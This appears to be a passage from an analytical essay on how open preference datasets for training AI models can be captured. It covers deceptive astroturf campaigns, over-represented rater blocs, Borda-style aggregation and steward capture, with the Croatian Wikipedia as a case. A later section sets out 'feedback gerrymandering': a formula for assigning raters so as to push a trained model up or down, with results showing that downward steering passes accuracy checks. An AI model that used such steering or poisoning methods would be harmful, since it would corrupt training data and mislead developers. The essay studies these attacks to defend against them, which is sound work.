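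California has since written part of the view into law. The governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text. The law bars anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may use AI for their own letters if they send roughly as many as a person ordinarily would. The law doesn't require anyone to name a sponsor. The word "knowingly" may protect a client who is several contracts away from the fraud, as the broadband companies were.

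### Genuine campaigns and false accusations

The air regulators had text to examine. South Coast's staff looked at language patterns and technical data before they contacted anyone, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, and they still describe organised email campaigns as difficult to verify. A steward has only the vote itself and perhaps a time, an account and a network address. If three hundred charity members log on the same evening, many for the first time, and favour the same kind of answer, they will leave much the same trace as one person running 300 accounts.

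Asking contributors to confirm their votes would help if the steward can reach them and they reply, but fewer than 3% replied in Los Angeles. Proof of identity would screen out most invented people, the crudest form of deception. It would not reveal a sponsor or an insincere choice, and the steward has almost no way to check for these subtler deceptions.

Screening can also harm real contributors by flagging them as fake. Suppose that 10,000 people contribute to a dataset and 200 of them are fake. A screening program that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real people would flag 180 fakes and 490 real contributors, so nearly three quarters of the people flagged would be real. The error rate would probably be higher for members of an honest campaign, whom the second view is meant to protect, because they behave alike.

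Two Californian groups made a similar argument against SB 1159. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1159* (2026), Oakland Privacy objects that officials could not reliably separate legitimate bulk emails from fraudulent ones without invading the senders' privacy. Californians may speak at local public meetings under an alias, and many have good reasons to. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare an inconvenient person an AI and leave their comment off the record. The legislature then added the protection for people who use AI to write their own letters, but it is still difficult to tell legitimate emails from fraudulent ones.

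Accusations can also serve one side of a dispute. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation that supported the Los Angeles rules, has called the opposing campaign disturbing, and its *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) publicised a request for a formal inquiry. The suspicions were reasonable, but if the agency had thrown out all 20,000 emails, it would have silenced at least the two people who confirmed theirs. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club adviser, told Planning Magazine that every fake makes all comments less credible, and that the safeguards agencies add in response will discourage real people from taking part.

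### Scripts and pay

Even a steward who could detect every lie would face some hard cases. Suppose the animal charity sends its members a one-line instruction for their rating evening to choose whichever answer mentions the hens' welfare. The members are real, they care about hens, and the charity publishes the instruction. Petitions and form letters work like this, and few people call a signature insincere because the signer didn't write the text.

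A rating is supposed to record which of two answers a person preferred after reading both. Suppose the welfare answer confuses barn eggs with free-range ones. If the 300 members read carefully, perhaps 60 would reject it for that mistake, and it would win the overall vote 700 to 600. If all 300 follow the guide instead, the vote is 760 to 540, as in the original example. In the idealised case with β at 0.1, that change raises the odds of the flawed answer from a little under 5 to 1 to about 30 to 1. The members sincerely hold the value behind the guide, but 60 of their votes are not sincere judgments of the answers.

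Defenders of the second view could therefore require that members read both answers and be free to depart from the guide. They can't object to guidance itself, because AI companies also give their paid raters written guidelines. Developers can allow for guidelines they know about, but when a script is unpublished, they mistake one organiser's instruction for hundreds of separate opinions.

Payment is harder to judge. PRISM paid its raters by the hour, and nobody thinks this made their ratings false, since the money did not depend on which answer they chose. A sponsor who pays only for favourable votes is buying insincere ones, but a careful sponsor can avoid this. A reactor company could survey the public, pick out people who already like nuclear power and pay them by the hour to rate answers about energy, without giving them any instructions. Every vote would be honest, but the company would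 get nearly the same result as if it had bribed a random crowd, because it chose raters who already agreed with it.

Under the second view, the scheme is wrong if the company hides its role but acceptable if it publishes its name and method of recruitment, however many raters it can afford. The same goes for the broadband industry's campaign. If the lead generators had done their job, they would have found 8.5 million people who agreed with repeal and were glad to get a gift card, and a line naming Broadband for America would have made their comments legitimate. Anyone who would still object to that campaign must be objecting to something other than deception.

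## The view that over-representation is capture even when everyone is honest

Holders of the third view would object to a campaign like the broadband industry's in a preference dataset even if all its supporters were real and its sponsorship public. They see such a dataset as a measurement of some public, like an opinion poll. A pollster who adds a busload of party members to a random sample gets the wrong answer, even if every one of them tells the truth. On this view, a bloc captures a dataset when its share of the ratings exceeds its share of the public by enough to change the result.

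The size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose a group makes up a fraction s of the public but supplies a fraction t of the ratings. Write p_g for the proportion of the group that prefers a given answer, and p_o for the proportion of everyone else. The dataset then overstates the public's support for that answer by

$$(t - s)(p_g - p_o)$$

If the first 1,000 visitors in the hen example are a fair sample, a tenth of the public cares about hens and 46% would choose the welfare answer. Once the charity's 300 supporters arrive, people who care about hens supply 400 of the 1,300 ratings, or 31%, up from 10%. All of them choose the welfare answer, compared with 40% of everyone else, so measured support rises by about 0.21 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points, to 58%.

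The formula has no term for honesty or motive. It also shows that over-representation can be harmless. For example, left-handed people could supply half of the ratings about hens without affecting the result if they think about hens much as right-handed people do.

Collecting more ratings doesn't reduce the error from over-representation if the mix of raters stays the same. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would win the presidential election, but Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine's mailing list over-represented people with cars and telephones, and Landon's supporters were more likely to reply.

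### Reading reasons and counting ratings

Officials can judge letters by their content rather than their number, but a training procedure can't do this with ratings, so organised contribution differs from the letter-writing campaign to which its defenders often compare it. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Commenter's Checklist* warns that commenting on a proposed rule "is not a vote", and that one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters. According to ACUS, courts have required agencies to show that they considered and answered any comment that raises a significant issue. A single such comment creates that duty, and 999 copies of it add no further issue to answer.

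The copies still have some value. The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021) argues that individuals usually give detailed reasons, and that agencies shouldn't dismiss a comment because a campaign group suggested its wording. Companies also get help with wording, since they pay professionals to draft their comments.

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 comments, evenly split, and a union's members then send 1,000 identical ones in favour. An official can treat the new comments as one more argument. If the same people rate a pair of answers instead, the count goes from 500–500 to 1,500–500. In the idealised case with β at 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving the answer the union's members prefer go from even to about 59,000 to 1.

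Some stewards collect reasons. Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM's participants commented on each conversation in their own words, writing 29 words on average, and CoVal records criteria for good answers. A steward could read these and notice that 300 raters had the same thought, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the choices.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, since officials also notice how many comments they receive. The Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University concludes from limited research that the quality of comments matters more to agencies than the quantity, but adds that mass comments may have political influence. The broadband industry paid for its comments because it expected volume to help. Still, an official who gives weight to volume has made a decision that others can criticise, whereas a developer who trains on raw ratings gives weight to volume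 by default.

### Who turns up

Some groups are more likely than others to form a bloc, which makes even honest blocs more damaging. The economist Mancur Olson explained why groups differ in 1965, and *collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry, restates his argument. People who share an interest all benefit from a successful campaign, whether or not they helped. A member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million.

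Suppose favourable chatbot answers about nuclear power were worth 10 million dollars in total to four reactor companies, and balanced answers were worth the same total to ten million electricity customers. An equal share would be 2.5 million dollars for each company and one dollar for each customer. If a rating campaign cost 100,000 dollars, any one of the companies could pay for all of it and still make a large profit.

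Large groups can overcome this problem with what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalise those who don't. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and doctors' associations offer their members publications, referrals and insurance. The unemployed have nothing comparable. Olson observes that in every major country, most consumers don't belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers. He concludes that collective action tends to favour people who are already well placed.

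The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had already attacked the pluralists on similar grounds in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He thought organised groups represented only a fraction of a minority. He complained that in the pluralist heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent", a line quoted in MDWiki's *Elmer Eric Schattschneider*. Kay Lehman Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady borrowed the image for *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012). According to the textbook chapter *The Institutional Context of American Politics*, they found that Americans of high social and economic status still had a disproportionately loud political voice.

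Olson's theory fits companies better than causes. It assumes people weigh what they personally gain against the money and effort required, but a volunteer for an animal charity gains little personally from better-kept hens. Rating answers also takes little effort and can be fun. An open dataset may therefore attract enthusiasts more than wealthy people, which would give it a different skew from the one Schattschneider described.

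Some people who hold the third view also make a moral argument based on equal votes. In an election, a citizen who cares intensely gets one vote, just like a citizen who barely cares. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court ruled against Alabama's legislative districts. The largest senate district had about 41 times as many people as the smallest, yet each elected one senator. The ruling didn't depend on any voter having lied. In an open dataset that counts every rating equally, someone who rates 41 pairs has 41 times as much influence as someone who rates one.

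Pluralists can reply that elections also reward the side that gets its supporters to the polls, and nobody calls high turnout capture. But the comparison is weaker when a dataset accepts many ratings from the same person, because even the most enthusiastic voter gets only one ballot.

### Ratings as votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning combines raters' judgments in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that usually gives each candidate points according to its place in every voter's ranking. For ratings, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater chooses it over another answer. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, in which case the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda counts.

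Suppose 100 people rate three answers to a question about which eggs to buy. The first answer discusses only price, the second adds a sentence on the hens' welfare, and the third advises against buying eggs. Sixty people like the first answer best and the third least. The other 40 like the second best and the first least.

| Answer | Chosen over price only | Chosen over added sentence | Chosen over advice against eggs | Average |
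|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Added sentence on welfare | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Advice against eggs | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The answer with the added sentence wins because it beats the third answer every time, even though 60% of the raters prefer the price-only answer to it. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these figures predicts that 58% of people would choose the answer with the added sentence over the price-only answer, but only 40% did. Without the third answer, the price-only answer would have won.

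If an egg producers' association sends 21 people who sincerely share the majority's ranking, the price-only answer moves into first place, with an average of 66.9% against 66.5%. The association could get the same result without sending anyone if 21 of the original 60 lied by choosing the advice against eggs over the added sentence whenever they saw that pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues emphasise the incentive to lie, a known weakness of the Borda count. People who hold the third view find it striking that 21 honest people can also change the winner.

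Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with no bloc. A company trains a chatbot to help with college admissions and asks its customers, who mostly come from richer families, which answers they prefer. Most don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who need the money.

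A representative sample might not fix this. Suppose that 20% of all students have low incomes, and that including information about the grant is worth 20 points to each of them but annoys every other student enough to lose them one point. Including it would benefit students by 3.2 points on average, but students in a perfectly proportional sample would reject it 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. This complicates the third view, since accurate proportions can still produce a bad answer for a minority with a lot at stake. Giving extra weight to strong feelings is also risky, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

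They propose that a reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, which would at least reveal where raters disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers' text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use such a drop to find disputed topics, but not to tell whether the raters were divided in the same proportions as the public.

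### Volunteers without a campaign

OpenAssistant is a useful test of the third view because its volunteers were recruited openly and had no common cause. Köpf and colleagues report that 89.1% of the 270 people who answered a survey on the project's chat server identified as male, and that the respondents' median age was 26. The respondents were about 2% of the contributors, and active members were probably more likely to reply. Spanish was the second-largest language because prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community had publicised the project.

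Contributions were also uneven. Köpf and colleagues think this probably over-represents the values and interests of the most active users, but they call for more research on how much it matters when everyone has the same clear task. The points and leaderboards that kept volunteers working are selective incentives in Olson's sense, and they attract people who enjoy them.

The project had some protection against the volunteers' leanings. Under its guidelines, they were to put accuracy and helpfulness first and not rank replies on personal beliefs. Three people ranked each set of replies, and software merged their rankings by a method called ranked pairs before the reward model was trained. The method starts with the strongest majority preference and adds weaker ones unless they contradict those already accepted. Applied to all 100 people in the egg example, it would put the price-only answer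 first, so the Borda result doesn't apply directly to OpenAssistant.

However, merging can make a skewed sample more lopsided. If three raters drawn at random from the egg example ranked the answers, the ranking that 60% of raters hold would win about 65% of the time. An over-represented group would gain in the same way.

In a preliminary test of political leanings, Köpf and colleagues found that a model trained on the data was more balanced than ChatGPT. They warn against relying on this result, but it suggests that a narrow set of contributors doesn't always produce a one-sided model. Over-representing a group matters only on questions where its members differ from other people.

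If the third view is right, young men may have captured OpenAssistant's data without trying to. Many people would rather call that bias and keep "capture" for cases where somebody gained control. Holders of the third view can accept that word as long as stewards treat the error as equally serious, since a model trained on the data would learn the same thing whatever the error is called.

### Choosing the raters in advance

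A steward who accepts the third view could correct the balance afterwards with volume caps or weights, or choose a representative sample from the start. PRISM used representative sampling for Britain and the United States, with samples of at least 300 people matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues still found some differences from the census, which they partly corrected. A sample matched on those three traits may also still differ from the population on others, such as religion or views on farming.

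Kirk and colleagues used the samples to test how much the choice of raters matters. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people, let each group choose its favourite from 21 chatbot models, and measured how well the choice suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to make a poor choice. In the American sample, all-male groups tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. Groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but worse choices for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model was chosen only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

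This supports the claim that the mix of raters affects who benefits. But the groups chose among finished models, and the experiment didn't measure how the mix affects a model during training.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, built preference data from an existing survey, which avoids the expense of recruiting people in dozens of countries to rate answers. The Integrated Values Survey has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries, collected by trained interviewers from nationally representative samples. For the first release, the researchers selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world. Language models then turned each person's answers into realistic requests to a chatbot, each with a reply the person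 would supposedly prefer and one they would supposedly reject. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

A campaign can't enrol its supporters in a survey that has already finished. However, no survey respondent rated a chatbot's answer. Language models inferred the preferences, wrote all the text in English and may have added details. The method also provides little information about subjects the survey left out.

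Agarwal and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for five countries and compared their answers with national scores from a different study of cultural values. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. When people in India, Brazil and Japan judged which of two answers was more typical of their country's values, they chose the trained model's answer over the original model's about 66% of the time, though the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. The trained models remained much more alike than the countries are, keeping only about 18% of the variation between countries. A simpler method, which trained models to imitate the preferred answers, kept 30%. So training can lose much of the diversity in even carefully balanced data.

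### Which public?

The formula for over-representation uses s, the group's share of the public, which depends on which public the steward has in mind. Suppose half the raters in a dataset are religious, compared with 30% of a chatbot's users, 50% of the country's citizens and 80% of the world's people. The dataset over-represents religious raters relative to users, over-represents secular raters relative to the world, and is balanced relative to citizens.

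Users have a good claim to be the group a preference dataset represents, because they receive the answers. But people who can't afford a chatbot, or don't trust one, may still have to live with its effects on others. A steward also has to define "users" carefully. If the term includes everyone who visits the rating site, no bloc can be over-represented, because its members count as users as soon as they visit.

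Citizens are a natural choice for a project like the French government's arena, which taxpayers fund, but a less obvious one for Arena, whose votes help train models that people use around the world. The widest standard would count everyone affected, including the egg farmer who has never used a chatbot and arguably the hens. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle would give almost everyone a say, since it is hard to know whom a decision will affect before it is made.

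Giving each rater an equal vote doesn't ensure fair representation either. PLURAL has 100 people from India and 100 from Zimbabwe. If a developer pooled the two sets, each Zimbabwean would count for about 90 times as much as each Indian, a wider gap than in Alabama's senate. Sampling in proportion to population would fix that, but Zimbabwe would then have about one rater for every 90 from India. Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by training a separate model for each country.

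Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that a country's average values are the right target. A model that assumes every user shares those values risks stereotyping people. Faithful representation can also conflict with other principles. PLURAL includes answers that defend bribery, or greater rights to jobs for men than for women, where survey respondents held those views. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide what developers should do with such answers.

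A vote can't decide which public to use, because someone must first decide who may vote. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this democracy's boundary problem in 1983. In practice the steward decides, sometimes based on what data is available. PRISM has census-matched samples for Britain and the United States because those were the only countries for which such samples were available. If people who care strongly about hens make up at most 15% of any plausible public, a dataset in which they supply 31% of the ratings clearly over-represents them. In closer cases, the steward's choice of public can determine whether a bloc counts as too large, even if no ratings change.

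## The view that capture happens to the people who run the dataset

A steward who decides who counts as the public also decides which blocs are too large, and can overrule any of them. The fourth view therefore holds that it is the steward who gets captured. A charity can send 300 supporters to rate answers about hens, but this only puts pressure on the steward, who decides whether to count their votes, which prompts to use and which answers raters see. Holders of this view consider such pressure a normal part of running an open dataset. They think capture begins when the steward gives in and starts to run the dataset for one interest's benefit.

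### Regulation that an industry acquires

The idea comes from the study of government. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He was attacking the belief that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. People now closely associate the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

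One of his examples is the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits tended to be stricter where railway hauls were short, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good.

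Stigler also argued that an industry would want rules rather than money because new firms would claim a share of any subsidy, whereas rules that limit entry keep them out. A group that won over a steward would gain a similar advantage. Without the steward's help, a charity has to recruit raters again for each new release, and its opponents can do the same. A rule about who may rate, or which answers appear, would stay in effect for years and bind its opponents too.

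Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from its effects, so if an industry gained, he took that as a sign of what the rule was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every public decision benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They also think scholars have accepted colourful evidence too readily. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission, because the commission would come to take the railways' side. The letter contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, but writers have quoted it ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission.

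Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly. An industry captures regulation when its own deliberate actions repeatedly turn the rules, or the way officials apply them, away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore prove three things:

1. what the public interest is, stated so that evidence or argument could show the statement to be wrong;
2. that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
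3. that the industry meant this to happen, and did something effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss admit that such a strict standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. They write mainly about industries, though they note that labour unions and activists can also capture a regulator.

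Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is worse off than it should be but still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rules or entirely new ones. In "corrosive" capture, officials weaken rules or stop enforcing them. In cultural capture, officials come to think like the people they regulate, perhaps without noticing. Even then, Carpenter and Moss want evidence that the industry set out to shape the officials' thinking.

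### Applying the test to a dataset

In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests identifying the public interest from laws that elected politicians have passed and courts have upheld. The nearest equivalent for a dataset is the purpose its makers usually state in the paper or web page that introduces it. The French government promised more data in French, so the large share of French in its arena fulfils that purpose. The same share would need explaining in a dataset whose makers had promised to represent the world.

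To see how the second and third parts work, suppose an egg producers' association offers to fund the dataset in the hen example and asks the steward for two changes. The first is to exclude accounts less than a month old, which would delete the votes of the charity's 300 newly arrived supporters. The second is to stop showing raters any answer that mentions the hens' welfare. The association would pay for both changes and gain from both. But excluding the new accounts would return the count to 460 against 540, the result from a fair sample of the public, so it wouldn't be a move away from the public interest. Only the second change would be capture, because it would move the dataset away from the public interest by preventing raters from choosing answers that mention welfare.

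The test also protects stewards from loose accusations. AI companies have an obvious motive to influence Arena, which ranks their models, and they benefit from the conversation data it shares with them. Carpenter and Moss do not accept motive and benefit as proof of capture. An accuser would also have to show that Arena had moved away from its stated purpose and that the companies had caused the move.

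The test fits less well when the interested party founded the dataset. OpenAI ran the CoVal study, chose the prompts and decided which of the resulting changes to adopt in its own rules. No outsider had to win over the steward, and the dataset had no earlier, neutral version to move away from. Stigler's account fits this case better, because he thought regulation was often designed for the industry from the start.

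If a steward fails the test, the degree of capture affects what developers should do. Suppose an association has kept animal welfare out of the answers about eggs but left 50,000 other comparisons alone. Developers could drop the egg questions and use the rest. They would have to abandon the whole dataset only if they could no longer tell which parts the steward had biased.

### The Croatian Wikipedia

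A better-documented takeover happened at Wikipedia, where the volunteers who write each language edition also choose its administrators, who can block other users. According to *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024), a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. Jasenovac, for example, was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled a Nazi puppet state in Croatia during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death counts of known deniers the same weight as historians' figures.

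The group first gained control of the administrative posts. Kharazian and colleagues learned from their interviews that the founding editors became much less active between 2005 and 2007. For a time, the leader of the next generation was "practically the only active bureaucrat", Wikipedia's title for a user who can appoint administrators. A second leader moved decisions into private chat groups and installed friendly administrators, along with two checkusers, who can see technical data such as network addresses and use it to investigate fake accounts. One of the checkusers later fabricated technical data to clear this second leader.

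Because people friendly to the group held the posts, it could deal with critics one by one. The edition had no written policy on blocking users and no set procedure for removing an administrator. When one editor pointed out the far-right bias, an administrator blocked that editor under a rule against hate speech. Many others gave up and left, so fewer people remained to object.

Editors had complained since about 2007, but the wider Wikipedia community did not ban the group's leading administrator until November 2020. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, then commissioned an outside expert to investigate. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, summarises the report, in which the expert called the affair "project capture". The expert partly blamed the creation of separate national editions alongside the shared Serbo-Croatian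 one, because it sorted editors by viewpoint and left the Croatian edition with too few people who disagreed. The expert also found that Wikipedia's global complaints process had failed, and advised the Croatian editors to choose administrators jointly with their neighbours. An official conceded that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

The split can't be the whole explanation, because it also produced the Serbian and Bosnian editions, and nobody took those over. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared all four editions by interviewing 15 Wikipedia contributors and staff.

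| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Reading devices per month | What the interviewees described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million | closed leadership; few written limits on administrators |
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million | open leadership; detailed written limits |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million | small readership |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million | little appeal to nationalists |

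The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were less attractive targets. The Serbian edition was as attractive as the Croatian one, but its founders had shared power early. One founder recalled making anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and letting them appoint others after two. The edition also adopted written rules for removing administrators, which limited voting to people with enough recent edits and an account at least three months old. The Croatian group had used fake accounts to rig such votes. One Serbian edition editor estimated that its liberals and right-wingers were split about 50–50, which made it hard for either side to take over.

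The comparison relies on one captured edition and a few people's recollections. None of the three researchers speaks the languages fluently, most interviewees opposed the takeover, and two former administrators who reportedly played key roles didn't reply. Still, editors have reported similar problems at the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions, and the Foundation banned several Chinese-language administrators in 2021 over fears of infiltration.

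The Croatian case nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard. Wikipedia's principle of neutrality defines the public interest, other editions' articles on Jasenovac show how far the Croatian one had moved, and the appointment of allies shows intent and action. The case also complicates the fourth view, because when contributors elect the people in charge, deception among contributors is one way to capture those posts. Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture* notes that the group ran a network of fake accounts to simulate grassroots support for its policies.

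Companies, universities and government bodies run most of the preference datasets described so far, so an interest group would more likely gain control of one through funding or hiring than through an election. This kind of capture might also be harder to expose. Wikipedia's public history showed every change to the Jasenovac article, but removing the administrators still took more than ten years. A steward who changes the prompts or the choice of raters may leave no public trace.

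### Steering honest raters

A steward can also bias a dataset by choosing who judges which response, without altering a rating or turning anyone away. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example with two people who each have time to judge one chatbot response. Alice is more likely than Bob to call a response about health unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call a response about politics unsafe. Both responses may pass if Alice judges the political one and Bob the health one, but both may fail if Alice and Bob swap. Either way, each response gets one honest judgment.

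The name comes from electoral gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw districts to change who wins without changing any votes. In the experiments, a collector assigns people to items. The collector may be the steward, or somebody to whom the steward has delegated the scheduling. It knows how each person judged earlier items and uses this to forecast how they would judge new ones. Write ŷ_ip for the forecast of person i's judgment of item p, and let m_ip be 1 if that person gets that item and 0 otherwise. To push a model towards "unsafe", the collector looks for the assignment that maximises

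$$\sum_{i,p} m_{ip}\,\hat{y}_{ip} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_p m_{ip} = r_i, \qquad \sum_i m_{ip} = k_p$$

The two conditions fix each person's workload r_i and the number of people k_p who judge each item. To push the other way, the collector minimises the same sum. The assigned people then give their real judgments, and a model learns to predict each item's average judgment from its content. Because workloads are fixed, the collector can't give the harshest people more work, and can gain only from differences in what people are harsh about.

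Liu and colleagues simulated this with existing data in which each person had judged many items. They let the collector choose which judgments to use, and compared the result with neutral assignments, drawn at random under the same conditions. The first tests used DICES, a collection of judgments on the safety of chatbot conversations. In these tests, the conditions also fixed how many people from each demographic group judged each item. The table shows how much more often a small language model called new conversations unsafe after upward steering than after six neutral assignments, on average.

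| DICES test | People | Judgments used in training | Change in share called unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 104 | 312 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| S2 | 104 | 312 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| BASE | 144 | 432 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| LARGER | 144 | 1,296 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

S1 and S2 are two ways of dividing the same conversations into training and test items, and one effect is about twelve times the other. The S1 result is also less stable than its interval suggests. In an earlier comparison with only two neutral assignments, one model classified nothing as unsafe and the other classified 31% of conversations as unsafe. With so few judgments, chance had a large effect. The steered model labeled 72% of conversations unsafe, including about two thirds of those that most raters considered safe, so a developer who checked it would probably have noticed.

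The evidence from LARGER is weaker still. Compared with the first two neutral assignments, upward steering appeared to lower the share classified as unsafe by 5.5 points. The sign later changed, almost entirely because Liu and colleagues compared it with six different neutral assignments instead. Downward steering had no clear effect on the model's decisions in any of the DICES tests. In S2, for example, the neutral models already classified nothing as unsafe, so the share couldn't fall. A second language model moved in the intended direction by 37 points in S1 and 2.4 points in S2. Assignment can therefore have a large effect in a small dataset, but the DICES tests don't show that it usually does.

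Liu and colleagues got more consistent results from road videos. Forty-eight people had rated how hazardous each clip looked. The collector gave each person 18 of 288 training clips, with three people per clip, and an image model learned to predict the ratings. Upward steering raised the model's scores for new clips by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and raised the share it marked as highly hazardous by 12.5 percentage points. Downward steering lowered the scores by 3.5 points and the share by 9.5 percentage points.

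Checking the model's accuracy would have exposed upward steering but not downward steering. A neutrally trained model made smaller errors than a simple rule that gave every clip the average past rating. Upward steering removed about 85% of that advantage, while downward steering removed only about 7%. A steward who wanted roads to look safer could have lowered the scores and still published a model that performed almost as well as a neutrally trained one.

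The collector needs to know who said what. When Liu and colleagues shuffled each person's past road ratings among different clips, the gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to about zero. In S1, the collector had much less effect when it could link 10 past items to each person than when it could link 100. A steward could therefore reduce the risk by keeping individual records from whoever schedules the work.

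A public assignment rule is another safeguard. Liu and colleagues used a rule that didn't depend on anyone's judgments to set half of the road assignments, and let the collector set the rest. The gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and from 9.0 to 3.5 for a second image model. The rule didn't reduce anyone's work or discard any judgments. They tested this only on the road videos, and the remaining gap shows that a collector who controls half the assignments can still steer the results.

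Other safeguards were less reliable. Requiring each person to judge a fixed mix of content narrowed the gap on the road videos but showed no clear benefit on DICES. Adjusting the road model's scores to match a separate set of ratings weakened the effect on its decisions, and a more flexible adjustment left no clear effect. This kind of adjustment requires ratings that the collector didn't steer. Liu and colleagues also recommend that audits record the assignment rules and what the collector knew. A steward could publish these records with the data.

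Both experiments used ratings of single items. Preference datasets usually contain choices between two answers, and Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical proof for these. In its smallest case, 27 people each have a ranking of three answers, such as the three answers about eggs. If everyone judged all three pairs, each pair would split 15 to 12. If each person has time for only one pair, nine people judge each. A collector who knows all the rankings can then make each pair come out 7 to 2 for the true majority or 6 to 3 against it. The collector can choose the winner of every pair separately, even if the results contradict one another.

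The proof uses a carefully constructed group with narrow majorities and assumes the collector knows everyone's ranking, which no real collector would. Lopsided opinions are safer, but when nine of 27 people judge a pair, a majority is certain to survive only if it is at least 23 to 4. The result still matters for the third view's main remedy, recruiting a balanced panel, because that remedy gives the steward control over who rates what. Balancing the group on each item didn't stop the collector in S1, where every conversation had a fixed number of men and women. Arena's steward has less opportunity to match people to subjects because visitors type their own prompts.

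### A blameless steward

People who hold the third view reply that an honest steward can still publish a dataset filled by one bloc. Suppose the steward in the hen example has no ties to the charity, set the rules long before the charity's rating evening, and applies them to everyone. The file still shows 58% support for the welfare answer, compared with 46% among the public. A developer who trains on it gets the same model as if the charity had bribed the steward to accept the votes.

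Defenders of the fourth view can answer that the two cases need different remedies. An honest steward who learns of the skew can reweight the ratings or collect more, whereas a captured one will resist correction, as the Croatian administrators did for years. That is a good reason to watch stewards closely, but it doesn't help a developer who trained on the dataset before anyone noticed the skew.

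Carpenter and Moss's definition doesn't settle the dispute, because it isn't obvious which part of a dataset corresponds to regulation. If it is the steward's rules, the charity captured nothing. If it is the ratings, the charity's evening meets all three requirements, because the charity recruited people to move the dataset away from the public's opinion. The young men who dominated OpenAssistant would not count as capturing it under either reading, since none of them set out to change whose values it reflected.

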